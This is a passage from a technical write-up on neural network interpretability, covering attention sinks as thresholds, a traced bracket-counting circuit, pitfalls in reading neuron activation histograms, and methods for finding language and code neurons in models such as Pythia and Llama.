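A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so they can't all be zero. When many heads have nothing to contribute, they put most of their attention on the start token. Researchers call this an *attention sink*. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai et al., 2024) found that the start token's values in Llama-3.1-8B are much smaller than those of other tokens, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

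Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that some tasks require a sink. In the paper's task, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a special trigger token, and zero everywhere else. If a one-layer softmax model does this almost perfectly, it must put nearly all its attention on the start token at all non-trigger positions. If ordinary tokens received some of that attention, their values would have to be close to zero to keep the output at zero, and they would then add almost nothing to the average at the trigger. With several layers, at least one layer must have a sink at some position. Ran-Milo also showed that attention with ReLU in place of softmax can do the task without a sink, since its weights don't have to sum to 1.

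Some recent models have a built-in attention sink. Each attention head in gpt-oss has a learned sink score with no value attached, which *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes as a "skip" option. DeepSeek-V4 also has a sink parameter, but *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that the first token can still receive substantial attention in that model. Measuring how far a head is switched off therefore requires counting attention to both the built-in sink and the first token.

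A sink becomes a threshold when the evidence controls the scores. Each score is the product of a *query*, computed at the current position, and a *key*, computed at the position being scored. Suppose one relevant token has score s and the sink has score c. The relevant token then gets a weight of

e^s / (e^s + e^c) = sigmoid(s − c)

If the query grows with the evidence x, so that s = 4x, and the sink's score is fixed at 10, the head behaves like this:

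| Evidence x | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the relevant token | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.998 |

The head is nearly off at x = 1 and nearly fully on at x = 4, so it has both a threshold and a ceiling. The averaging head follows the same curve, because n / (n + 1) equals sigmoid(log n). It levels off more slowly because adding cues raises the score only logarithmically, whereas a stronger query raises it directly.

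Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2-7B that switches in this way between code and prose. It spread its attention over the text on GitHub samples and concentrated it on the first token on Wikipedia samples. Setting the head's output to zero made the model's predictions much worse on GitHub text but hardly changed them on Wikipedia. The head's activity therefore tracks a near-binary feature, and the model uses its output. But the experiment only compared two kinds of text and didn't vary the amount of evidence within either, so it's unknown how sharply the head switches on as signs of code accumulate.

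### A traced example: counting brackets

The clearest example of a model turning graded evidence into a yes-or-no decision comes from OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This left each neuron with few connections, which made the models easier to trace. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value.

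In one task, the model has to close a list with `]` if the list is flat and with `]]` if it is nested inside another list. Gao and colleagues traced the computation through four steps:

1. **Detecting brackets.** The embedding of the token `[`, which is the vector that the token contributes at the start of the model, writes to entries 759, 826 and 1711 of the residual stream.
2. **Averaging.** In layer 2, attention head 125 combines these three entries into a value that is active at every open bracket. The head's query is almost zero and its keys are constant, so it gives all positions equal weight and outputs the average over the text so far.
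3. **Storing the depth.** Head 125 writes this average to entry 1249, whose size represents the nesting depth.
4. **Applying a threshold.** In layer 4, head 80 uses entry 1249 as its query. Outside lists and in flat lists, the resulting score is far below the score of the head's sink, so the head stays off. In nested lists, the score is far above it, and the head writes a positive amount to entry 1079, which makes the model predict `]]`.

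The depth signal is still graded, with three meaningful values for text outside a list, inside one list and inside two. The model reduces these to a yes or no only in the last step, after it has combined the evidence.

The circuit measures the share of tokens that are open brackets rather than the nesting depth, so it could make mistakes. In an invented example, a flat list has 1 open bracket in 20 tokens, a nested list has 2 in 20, and a threshold of 0.075 separates their shares of 0.05 and 0.10. If a comment before the flat list adds one unmatched open bracket and another token, the share becomes 2/22, or 0.09, and the model should wrongly predict `]]`. If the nested list is 40 tokens long but still has 2 open brackets, its share falls to 0.05, and the model should wrongly predict `]`.

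Gao and colleagues found both failures. Unmatched brackets in a code comment made the model close a flat list with `]]`. Long nested lists made it predict `]`, and the error closely tracked the shrinking value of entry 1249. The second failure occurred in the complete model as well as the extracted circuit.

Long lists also caused errors in ordinary dense models of similar capability. This suggests that those models also average over the context, but the researchers didn't trace the models' circuits, and a different mechanism could have the same weakness.

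The four-step description omits a layer-3 attention block that also writes to entry 1249. The researchers removed this block and scaled up the layer-2 signal to compensate. They had evidence that the block was mostly redundant, since replacing its output with a rescaled copy of the layer-2 signal raised the model's loss by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 for setting the output to zero.

A more serious concern is that extracting a circuit can change how its parts work. A replication on three tasks in ordinary English, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But the same extraction method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did a nonsense task with over 95% accuracy. In another extracted circuit, a head gave every token equal weight, although the same head in the full model attended mainly to a person's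 name. Equal weighting is also the central step of the bracket circuit.

The rescaling step may account for part of this problem. Removing most of a model shrinks the rest of the residual stream, so a signal that remains is larger after rescaling. In the formula above, reducing R from 5 to 1 raises the rescaled value of a signal of size 1 from 0.20 to 0.71. The replication needed much larger circuits to reach the same accuracy when it kept the rescaling factors from the full model.

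The bracket circuit is less vulnerable to this criticism than most circuits. An artefact of extraction would not explain why the complete model fails on long lists, or why its failures track entry 1249, as averaging predicts.

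## Reading the distribution of activations

A histogram of a neuron's activations is quick to make and shows whether the neuron takes roughly two values on ordinary text, though a ceiling may be hard to see in a single neuron. But the histogram is easy to misread, because its shape depends on the activation function and the choice of text as well as on what the neuron detects.

### Making the histogram

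A careful procedure has five steps:

1. Sample text in its natural proportions, ideally from a mixture like the model's training data.
2. Record the neuron's value at every token, both before and after the nonlinearity.
3. Plot the raw number of tokens at each value, and also the density, which rescales each curve to the same total area.
4. Split the plot by whether the property, such as being Python, holds at each token.
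5. Compute summary statistics last.

If Python makes up 1% of the text, a million tokens will include about 10,000 Python tokens. That may be less evidence than it seems, since many will come from the same few files. A researcher can add more Python, but then has to weight the tokens to restore the natural proportions. In a sample that is half Python, each Python token should count 0.02 times and every other token 1.98 times.

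Gated neurons have several values worth recording, including the gate's output and the product of that output and the ungated factor. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares these two values in Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B on Wikipedia text in seven languages. About 25% of the gate outputs were positive, compared with about 50% of the products. In Llama, the neurons' average values for different languages were also about four times closer together in the products than in the gate outputs. Languages can therefore be much easier to tell apart from a neuron's gate output than from the product, which is the value that reaches the residual stream.

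Many studies count a neuron as active only when its value is positive, which can miss information carried by negative values. In the same experiments, 63% to 72% of the neurons that singled out English had a negative average on English text. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, looked for neurons whose pre-activations deviate most from a bell curve. In models with GELU or SiLU, the deviation was mostly on the negative side. For one such neuron in Pythia 1.4B, they took the ten pairs of similar inputs that it separated most. Both pre-activations were negative in eight of those pairs.

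The way tokens are labeled also affects the histogram. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that many neurons for programming languages don't fire inside code comments. If a researcher labels every token in a Python file as Python, the comments can add a second peak near zero to the Python histogram.

### The spike at zero

For most MLP neurons, the distribution of activations has a tall spike at or near zero, which the activation function can produce without any binary feature. Suppose a neuron's pre-activations follow a bell curve centred at −1 with a standard deviation of 1. ReLU turns every negative value into zero, which puts 84% of the tokens in the spike and leaves the other 16% in a tail to the right. The pre-activations vary smoothly through zero with no gap, even though the resulting distribution looks like an "off" state and an "on" state.

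GELU can turn one peak into two. Its lowest output is −0.17, for an input of about −0.75. The function is flat around that input, so many outputs fall close to −0.17. Outputs also collect just below zero, because GELU maps all very negative inputs to values near zero. With the bell curve above and bins 0.02 wide, about 24% of the tokens land between −0.17 and −0.15 and about 9% between −0.02 and 0, but about 7% land in each bin from −0.10 to −0.02. A coarser histogram would merge the two peaks into a single spike near zero. In both cases, a plot of the pre-activations shows the single bell curve.

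### How class balance changes the picture

The proportion of each kind of text in the sample can create or hide a second peak. Suppose a neuron's values follow a bell curve centred at 3 on Python and at 0 on all other text, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If half the tokens are Python, the combined density is 0.20 at each peak and 0.13 at the lowest point between them, so both peaks are visible.

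If only 1% of the tokens are Python, the density falls from 0.021 at 2.5 to 0.008 at 3 and keeps falling, so there is only one peak. Even at 3, the centre of the Python curve, slightly more than half of the tokens there are not Python. With these two curves, a second peak appears only when Python makes up at least 19% of the tokens. At 1%, the centres would have to be about 4.1 standard deviations apart for a second peak to appear.

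The neuron is the same in both samples, so a balanced dataset can suggest two states that would not be visible in ordinary text, and ordinary text can make it hard to see that a neuron separates Python well. Plotting the two classes separately avoids both mistakes, but the densities don't show how rare Python is. Python accounts for 93% of the tokens with a value above 1.5 in the balanced sample, but only 12% in the natural sample.

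Gurnee and colleagues ran into this problem with a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of arXiv papers. It classified title tokens with an F1 score above 0.95. (F1 combines the share of flagged tokens that are titles with the share of titles that the neuron flags, and 1 is perfect.) The density plot looked just as convincing. But by raw count, paper titles accounted for less than half of the neuron's activations, and the rest came from section titles.

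An invented example shows how the score can be so high. Suppose a million tokens include 1,000 from paper titles and 1,500 from section titles, and the neuron fires on all of these and nothing else. A test set with the 1,000 paper-title tokens and 1,000 random other tokens will contain only one or two section-title tokens. Nearly every activation in the test set will be on a paper title, compared with 40% in the full text.

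### Averaging over sequences

When Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that indicate a text's language or source, they averaged each neuron's activations over whole sequences. An average can't distinguish a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns, so they then recorded the activation at every token for the neurons they had found.

Averaging can also create two peaks. Suppose a neuron's activations have a mean of 0 on prose and 1 on Python, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. The combined histogram has one peak whatever the class balance. But the average of 100 independent activations from one class has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the class means are ten standard deviations apart. The histogram of these averages has two narrow peaks, although activations on individual tokens vary widely. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so real averages vary more,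 but the effect is the same.

Averaging activations over a mixed document can make a binary neuron look graded. If a neuron outputs exactly 1 on code and 0 on prose, its average over a tutorial that is half code will be 0.5, a value the neuron never takes.

### Summary statistics

Someone screening thousands of neurons can't inspect every histogram and has to rely on summary numbers. Each of the common ones misses something.

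The *dip test* measures how far a sample's cumulative distribution is from the nearest distribution with a single peak. It doesn't assume that the peaks have a particular shape, but it can miss shallow valleys between them. An equal mix of two bell curves of the same width has two peaks once their centres are more than 2 standard deviations apart. In simulations with 31,000 points, *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions* found that the test became reliably significant only when the centres were about 2.4 or 2.5 standard deviations apart. The test also can't detect a rare class that adds no peak of its own.

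The *bimodality coefficient* needs only the size of the sample, its skewness (how lopsided it is) and its excess kurtosis (roughly, how heavy its tails are compared with a bell curve). For a large sample it is

(skewness² + 1) / (excess kurtosis + 3)

A bimodality coefficient above 5/9 (about 0.56) is supposed to indicate two peaks. Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013), in *Good things peak in pairs*, showed that a lopsided distribution with one peak can exceed this threshold, and can score higher than a distribution with two. This is a serious flaw for neurons, because ReLU makes their activations lopsided. If the pre-activations follow a bell curve centred at zero, the ReLU outputs have a coefficient of 0.68. An equal mix of two bell curves 3 standard deviations apart has two obvious peaks but scores only 0.49.

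A *two-component mixture fit* looks for the two bell curves that together best match the data. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2009), in *The Bimodality Index*, developed a score based on such a fit to find genes that are highly active in some tumours but not in others. If the curves have equal width, their centres are δ standard deviations apart, and a share π of the data belongs to one of them, the index is

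√(π(1 − π)) × δ

Wang and colleagues recommend a cutoff of 1.1 because it matched the cases where they could see two peaks in plots. They warn that the Bayesian information criterion, the usual way to decide between one curve and two, favors two curves too often. Neurons probably present the same problem, since two bell curves usually fit a lopsided histogram better than one, even if it has only one peak.

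Researchers sometimes use kurtosis alone, taking negative excess kurtosis as a sign of two peaks. Wang and colleagues point out that this misses the two peaks when the classes are split about 20 to 80, because the excess is then close to zero. If the smaller class is rarer still, the excess becomes positive, as it would for a single peak with heavy tails.

*Class separation* requires labels. One measure is the overlap coefficient, the area shared by the two classes' density curves. It is 0 if the curves never overlap and 1 if they are identical. It doesn't change with the class balance, so it doesn't account for how rare the property is.

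Here is how these measures behave for bell curves centred at 0 and 3:

| Share of tokens with the property | 50% | 20% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of peaks | 2 | 2 (barely) | 1 |
| Bimodality coefficient (cutoff 0.56) | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Bimodality index (cutoff 1.1) | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| Excess kurtosis | −0.96 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Overlap coefficient | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Tokens above 1.5 that have the property | 93% | 78% | 12% |

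None of these numbers measures levelling off. The overlap coefficient can't measure it even in principle, because it depends only on the order of the values, as a threshold's accuracy does.

### Four shapes and what they suggest

**A spike near zero with a long tail** is typical of MLP neurons and is weak evidence about whether a feature is binary. The text that produces the tail is more informative, especially if the examples come from several points along it instead of only the top. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in a 70-million-parameter model that fires on "prime factors" and on many unrelated phrases. Across 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 examples would have concluded that the neuron detects one group of German words.

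Two narrow peaks are the best sign of a two-valued neuron. If the neuron saturates gradually, the upper peak should also have a steep right edge at the ceiling and a longer slope on the left from passages with few cues. But a clamp in the activation function can also produce a narrow upper peak, and so can an early-layer neuron that detects a single token, such as `def`, because its input is nearly the same each time.

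**Two broad peaks** mean that the neuron distinguishes two classes but its activation varies a lot within at least one of them. The variation may reflect the amount of evidence, in which case the neuron is graded. It may also be interference from other features added to a two-valued signal. The histogram looks the same either way, but the activation should rise with the number of cues only if the neuron is graded.

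**Several peaks** suggest a property with more than two values or a neuron that responds to several properties. The nesting-depth signal in OpenAI's bracket circuit could produce such a histogram, as could a neuron with a different typical activation for each of several languages. A two-component fit would lump some of the levels together.

### Distributions in real models

Activation distributions with two clear peaks seem to be uncommon. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) plots activations at three depths of Llama-3-8B. The inputs to the attention and MLP blocks roughly follow a bell curve around zero, and the values inside those blocks have a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails. But the plots pool many units, so a few two-peaked neurons would not show up.

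*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) looks at the activations of individual units in RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words. Most units have a single peak near zero, but the paper shows one with two peaks, neither at zero. The two peaks can't be a side effect of ReLU or GELU, because the units are entries of the attention heads' outputs, which don't pass through an activation function. For the same reason, the example is weak evidence about MLP neurons. The unit's activations also haven't been split by any property of the text, so it's unknown what the two peaks represent.

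*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026) reports a different pattern. The researchers recorded the activations of BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B on labelled texts, such as news stories about world affairs, sports, business or science and technology. Each unit's activations for a category roughly followed a bell curve, and in the most responsive units the curves for different categories had different centres. In one Llama unit, the typical values for science and technology stories were in the middle of the unit's range. Stories near the upper end of that range also involved business, such as subscription plans for Wi-Fi.

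Haider and colleagues assigned each category a range of 2.5 standard deviations on either side of its mean, which covers almost 99% of a bell curve. To test the ranges, they set a unit to zero only when its value fell inside the target category's range. In a GPT-2 model trained to classify news, this lowered accuracy by 85 percentage points on the target category and 6 on the others. Always setting the same units to zero lowered accuracy by 87 and 16 points, respectively.

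The ranges were much less selective in Llama. Targeting one category of encyclopedia article lowered accuracy by 99 points on that category and by 66 points on the others. The loss on the others was smaller than the 91 points they lost when the units were always set to zero, but it's hard to reconcile with the idea that each category has a range largely to itself. Ranges this wide overlap even when the categories are well separated. With bell curves centred at 0 and 3, the range for the upper category runs from 0.5 to 5.5 and includes 31% of the values from the lower one.

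The units in this study are entries of the residual stream, not MLP neurons, so nothing in the architecture favours a match between one unit and one feature. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a unit's activation as a simple measure of how much of a property is present, because a higher value may indicate a different topic instead of stronger evidence for the same one.

### Turning a strength into a probability

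Overlapping ranges are less of a problem if one asks how likely each concept is at a given strength. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, do this with Bayes' rule. They estimate the density of a unit's values for each concept and assume that all concepts are equally common. The probability of a concept at strength x is then

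P(concept | x) = density of x for that concept / sum of the densities of x for all concepts

They use this probability to suppress a concept. If a value lies within 2.5 standard deviations of the concept's mean, they multiply it by 1 − P(concept | x), and otherwise they leave it unchanged. This shrinks a value to nearly zero if it almost certainly indicates the concept, and by less if it is ambiguous.

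The assumption of equally common concepts matters a great deal for rare properties. For bell curves centred at 0 and 3, the probability of Python is:

| Strength | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python is half of the text | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Python is 1% of the text | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.95 |

At a strength of 2, the method would remove 82% of the value, although in natural text the token would have only a 4% chance of being Python. This is the class-balance problem again, and multiplying each density by the concept's natural frequency before applying the formula corrects it.

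Even with equal frequencies, the method did comparatively little damage. Fereidouni and colleagues tested it on Gemma-2-2B with five datasets. On the news categories, it reduced accuracy on the target by 35 points more than accuracy on the others, compared with 10 points more when they set whole units to zero. It raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 0.4, while zeroing whole units raised it by 16.9. On encyclopedia categories, zeroing whole units was slightly more selective (17 points against 11) but again raised perplexity far more.

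Shrinking a value towards zero also assumes that zero is neutral. In one unit that Fereidouni and colleagues plot, the values for all four news categories lie between about 40 and 120, so zero would be an extreme value for that unit.

### Why two peaks are not enough

As with the sentiment unit, two peaks alone don't establish saturation, because a histogram shows how often each output occurs but not how much evidence produced it. Plotting the activation against a separate measure of the evidence, such as the number of Python cues so far, would show how the two are related. If the activation on Python passages rises about fivefold as the number of cues grows from 12 to 60, the neuron is graded, even if its histogram has two fully separate peaks.

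## Finding language and code neurons with labelled text

Plotting a histogram requires choosing a neuron first, and even a small model has thousands. *Sparse probing* is a method for finding the neurons that best predict a given property of text, such as being written in French. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to seven models from the Pythia family, which the research group EleutherAI trained on the same texts in the same order. The models range from 70 million parameters and about 12,000 neurons to 6.9 billion parameters and about 524,000 neurons. All of them have GELU neurons without gates.

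The method needs labelled examples, a way to rank the neurons, and a simple classifier that predicts the label from the best neuron alone. If the classifier does well on new text, the researcher checks the neuron token by token and then ablates it.

### Choosing the examples

The neurons a search finds depend heavily on the negative examples, the texts that lack the property. Suppose someone looks for a Python neuron by comparing Python files with news articles. A neuron that responds to any code would score perfectly, and one that responds to indentation might do nearly as well. Better negative examples would be texts that resemble Python, such as Ruby scripts, pseudocode and English tutorials about Python.

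Easy and hard negatives rule out different unwanted neurons. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a researcher is looking for a neuron that responds to politicians' names. A neuron for politics in general will also pass if the only negatives are other people's names (hard negatives), while a neuron for any person's name will pass if they are all random tokens (easy negatives). A dataset with both kinds of negatives rules out both neurons.

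For natural languages, Gurnee and colleagues used speeches from the European Parliament in nine languages. The French texts resemble the others in subject and style, so a neuron that detects a topic is unlikely to be mistaken for one that detects French. However, the test can't distinguish a neuron that responds to French in general from one that responds only to parliamentary French. They took each excerpt from a random place in its document, because the opening may reveal the speaker's country. For nine programming and markup languages, they kept only files that an automatic classifier had identified with over 90% confidence. They also skipped the first 50 tokens, which often contain a licence in English.

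Some confounds remain anyway. A search for neurons that detect different kinds of athletes found one for ice hockey players, but its highest-activating tokens suggested that it detects Canadian topics.

### Ranking the neurons and scoring the best one

The simplest method ranks neurons by their average activation on the positive examples minus their average on the negative ones. Gurnee and colleagues compared this with more elaborate rankings by fitting a classifier to the top one to eight neurons from each. With one neuron, the classifier amounts to a threshold on that neuron's activation. The table gives the F1 score on held-out text for the best layer in each case, averaged over all models and more than 100 features.

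| Ranking method | F1, one neuron | F1, eight neurons | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.3 |
| Difference of averages | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.3 |
| Weights of a classifier on many neurons | 0.82 | 0.91 | 7.8 |
| Mutual information with the label | 0.83 | 0.89 | 32.2 |
| Search for the provably best set | 0.83 | 0.90 | 53.0 |

For finding a single neuron, the difference of averages works as well as any other method and is among the fastest. However, it favours neurons with large activations, which is a drawback when looking for saturating neurons. A neuron that outputs 100 on 1% of Python tokens and 0 everywhere else has the same difference as one that outputs 1 on every Python token and 0 elsewhere. Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation before ranking would correct this.

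The final score has to come from texts not used for ranking or fitting, because with thousands of candidates, some neurons will separate a small training set by luck. The score also depends on how common the property is in the test set. A classifier that always predicts "yes" gets an F1 of 0.67 if half the examples have the property, but 0.20 if one in nine does.

Precision and recall should accompany F1 because they distinguish false alarms from missed passages. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test passages are Python, and the neuron flags 120 passages, 90 of them Python. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.82. If the 30 false alarms are all Ruby, the neuron probably detects a broader property, such as scripting languages. High precision with low recall would suggest a narrower property, such as Python class definitions.

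Such mismatches are common with grammatical features. In Pythia 6.9B, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that fires on every passive verb but also on neighbouring prepositions. Another fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. Neither matches a standard grammatical category, and a single F1 score would not show how they differ.

### The French, Go and patent neurons

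Some of the clearest results were *context neurons*, which are active on most tokens of one kind of text. Gurnee and colleagues describe neurons for French, Go code and US patent office documents, among others.

Because the search used averages over whole passages, they then compared each neuron's response to the same token in different contexts. Many programming languages have the keyword `return`, but a neuron in layer 6 of Pythia 1B is active on it only in Go code. The neuron must therefore be using information from the surrounding text, rather than simply detecting tokens common in Go. Later layers might use this neuron to treat a `return` in Go differently from one in JavaScript.

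Gurnee and colleagues then set each neuron to zero at every token and measured the change in the model's loss. This raised the loss on the kind of text the neuron responds to and barely changed it on other text, but the size of the effect varied greatly. Zeroing one neuron in the 70-million-parameter model raised the loss on French by 8% on average, while zeroing one context neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter model raised the loss by only 0.2%.

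This is a fortyfold drop, and the larger model has about 43 times as many neurons. A natural explanation is that a larger model spreads the same job over more neurons, so each matters less. But the context neurons that Gurnee and colleagues plot for the largest model detect document sources, such as patents, so the two figures may differ because of the features being detected as well as the model sizes.

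The simple labels "code" and "French" both leave out exceptions. The code neurons do not fire inside comments, and the French neuron fires in other languages on French names and on words strongly associated with France. A single French name is weak evidence that a text is French, so comparing the neuron's activation on such names with its activation on French prose would help show whether the neuron's response is graded.

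This kind of search also cannot prove that a neuron detects nothing else, because a very rare second feature might not occur in a random sample. Gurnee and colleagues recommend looking for strong activations in texts where the property should be absent.

### Two effects of the German neuron

One context neuron with a better documented function is neuron 669 in layer 3 of Pythia 70M (L3N669), which detects German. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*. They fitted a one-neuron classifier to 16,000 activations, half from German text and half from English, and it reached an F1 of 0.97 on another 4,000.

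These negatives are easy, because a neuron for Germanic languages in general, or for anything other than English, could score as well. The result shows that L3N669 separates German from English. Dutch text would have been a harder test.

Quirke and colleagues ablated the neuron by fixing it at its average value on English text instead of zero, because other parts of the model may rely on the neuron's usual baseline. The ablation raised the fully trained model's loss on German by more than 10%.

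A neuron can affect the prediction in two ways. Its output travels along the residual stream to the end of the model, where it changes the logits. This is the *direct effect*. Later layers also read that output and change what they write, which is the *indirect effect*. Quirke and colleagues separated the two by swapping stored values between runs:

- **Direct effect:** Run the model normally and store the outputs of all later layers. Then run it again with the neuron ablated, but insert the stored outputs. The later layers can't react, so any change in the prediction comes straight from the neuron.
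- **Indirect effect:** Run the model with the neuron ablated and store the outputs of the later layers. Then run it with the neuron intact and insert those outputs. The neuron's own contribution is now normal, so any change comes from the later layers.

Both effects were large. To examine the direct effect, the researchers multiplied the neuron's output vector by the vector the model uses to score each token. The neuron strongly raised the logits of 188 frequent German tokens on average, while the average change for 188 frequent English tokens was close to zero. This matches the role that probability theory suggests for a language feature.

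The indirect effect works partly through neurons in later layers that recognise common three-token German sequences and predict how they end. These neurons do this only if L3N669 is active. Quirke and colleagues tested 189 such sequences, each placed after 20 random frequent German tokens so that the preceding text would not help predict the ending. Ablating L3N669 more than doubled the loss on these sequences. But they had chosen sequences that depended strongly on the neuron, so the increase is weak evidence about German sequences in general.

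Detectors of this kind would benefit from a German signal with a ceiling. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a neuron can require two features at once by computing

ReLU(g + n − 1)

Here g could be the German signal and n the match with a particular sequence. If each is either 0 or 1, the detector outputs 1 only when both are 1. But if g rises to 2 in a long German passage, the detector outputs 1 even without a match. To prevent this, the model would have to limit g, either in the German neuron's input or somewhere between that neuron and the detector. Quirke and colleagues didn't test whether L3N669 levels off.

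### How context neurons form during training

EleutherAI saved copies of the Pythia models throughout training, so researchers can track how a neuron changed. Quirke and colleagues found that German neurons appeared suddenly around the tenth checkpoint, when the model also gained most of its general ability to predict German and English. The timing may be partly an artefact, since the learning rate was still increasing then.

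Surprisingly many neurons detected German at that stage. In total, 229 neurons, almost 2% of the model's total, reached an F1 of at least 0.85 for detecting German at some point in training. Most lost this ability by about checkpoint 15, and ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss.

L3N669 itself became accurate long before it became important:

| Checkpoint | L3N669 |
|---|---|
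| 13 | F1 reaches 0.90 |
| 20 | Ablation raises the loss on German by 0.4% |
| 30 | F1 reaches 0.97 |
| 100 | Ablation raises the loss on German by over 10% |

The three-token sequences have a similar history. The model learned to predict them around checkpoint 10, and at first ablating L3N669 made almost no difference. The model gradually came to depend on the neuron, although its predictions of these sequences barely improved. Quirke and colleagues aren't certain why the model changed its method, but they suspect that the new one reduces interference.

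Whole layers can also lose language information during training. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) trained classifiers to identify the language of a text from the residual stream of BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model. After 1,000 training steps, the classifiers worked well at every layer. After 400,000 steps, accuracy was 57% at the first layer and dipped again in the middle layers, but recovered near the output, where the model has to choose words in a particular language.

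Riemenschneider and Frank argue that the model saves space by replacing separate representations for each language with shared ones. During training, the neurons that best predicted a concept such as "earthquake" in one language increasingly predicted it in other languages too. When the researchers used Spanish text to select a concept's neurons and then manipulated them, the model wrote about the concept in English. A similar process might explain why most of the early German neurons in Pythia disappeared, but no one has tested this explanation in the same model.

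### From single neurons to groups

The Pythia experiments date from 2023 and used models that are small by current standards. More recent studies mostly look at gated models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and usually select hundreds of neurons per language instead of one.

The common selection method is LAPE, short for "language activation probability entropy". As *Language Arithmetics* (2025) explains, it measures how often each neuron is active in each language and then scores how concentrated that activity is. If q is one language's share of the total after adding up the frequencies for all languages, the score is

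−Σ q log q

Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of German tokens and 5% of tokens in each of six other languages. Its shares are 0.67 for German and 0.056 for each of the others, so its score is 1.23. A neuron equally active in all seven languages would score 1.95. LAPE keeps the neurons with the lowest scores if they are active often enough in at least one language.

A neuron usually counts as active whenever its gate output is above zero. LAPE therefore gives the same score to a neuron that always outputs 0.1 on German and to one whose output on German ranges from 0.1 to 50. Because LAPE treats every neuron as either on or off, its success is not evidence that neurons behave that way.

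Later studies confirm that ablation can damage one language much more than others. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) found this for groups of language neurons, while removing random neurons had a negligible effect. It also found groups of neurons tied to a culture, which were largely separate from the language groups. Examples chosen to find French neurons may therefore also pick out neurons for French culture, because French texts are often about France.

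*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* selects neurons whose activation distributions for different languages overlap little, and sets them to their average value in the other languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the loss on the target language by 1.198 on average. As a stricter control, the paper shifted random neurons in the same layers by as many standard deviations, which raised the loss by only 0.013. The increase therefore depends on which neurons are shifted, not just on how far.

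The cleanest single-language neurons in Pythia seem less typical when more languages are studied. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) used LAPE to select about 400 neurons for each of 11 programming and markup languages and for English. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing one language's neurons usually hurt performance on that language most. The method worked poorly for C# and Java, whose representations are close to those of several other languages. In CodeLlama 7B, only removing the English neurons had a clearly selective effect. Kargaran and colleagues suspect that this model's heavy training on code led it to share neurons between programming languages.

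Natural languages share neurons too. In Llama-3.1-8B, 93.3% of the neurons that distinguished Chinese from other languages also distinguished at least one other language, most often Japanese, so a search for neurons specific to Chinese would have missed them. Changing the 232 neurons shared by exactly these two languages raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese.

Single neurons also seem to have limited importance in larger models, in line with the small effect in Pythia 6.9B. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), which includes models with 70 billion parameters, studied neurons critical to language processing in general. Masking any one of them had little effect, but masking the whole set made the models collapse. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues needed about 200 neurons, a small share of the model, to account almost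 completely for Llama 3.1 8B's choice between singular and plural verbs.

### Active does not always mean above zero

Neurons that mark a language with negative values can affect a model's output differently from those that mark it with positive values. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* divided its English neurons by whether their average gate output on English was positive or negative, then used each group to change the language in which Llama-3.1-8B wrote. The negative group switched the output from English to another language 75% of the time, compared with 15% for the positive group. The positive group was better at switching the output into English, succeeding 96% of the time compared with 71% for the negative group.

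LAPE can't find the negative group. These neurons are also a special case for saturation because the SiLU function never goes below about −0.28. This gives the gate output a lower bound, although the full activation of a gated neuron has none.

The same issue affects ablation. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) argue that setting a neuron to zero doesn't necessarily switch it off. When they zeroed language neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the model got worse at predicting text, but its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. They conclude that zeroing does little harm to tasks. However, in their question-answering results, the share of exact answers fell from 56% to 33% in Chinese and from 38% to 23% in Hindi, which doesn't fit this conclusion well.

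### Separation, importance and the amount of evidence

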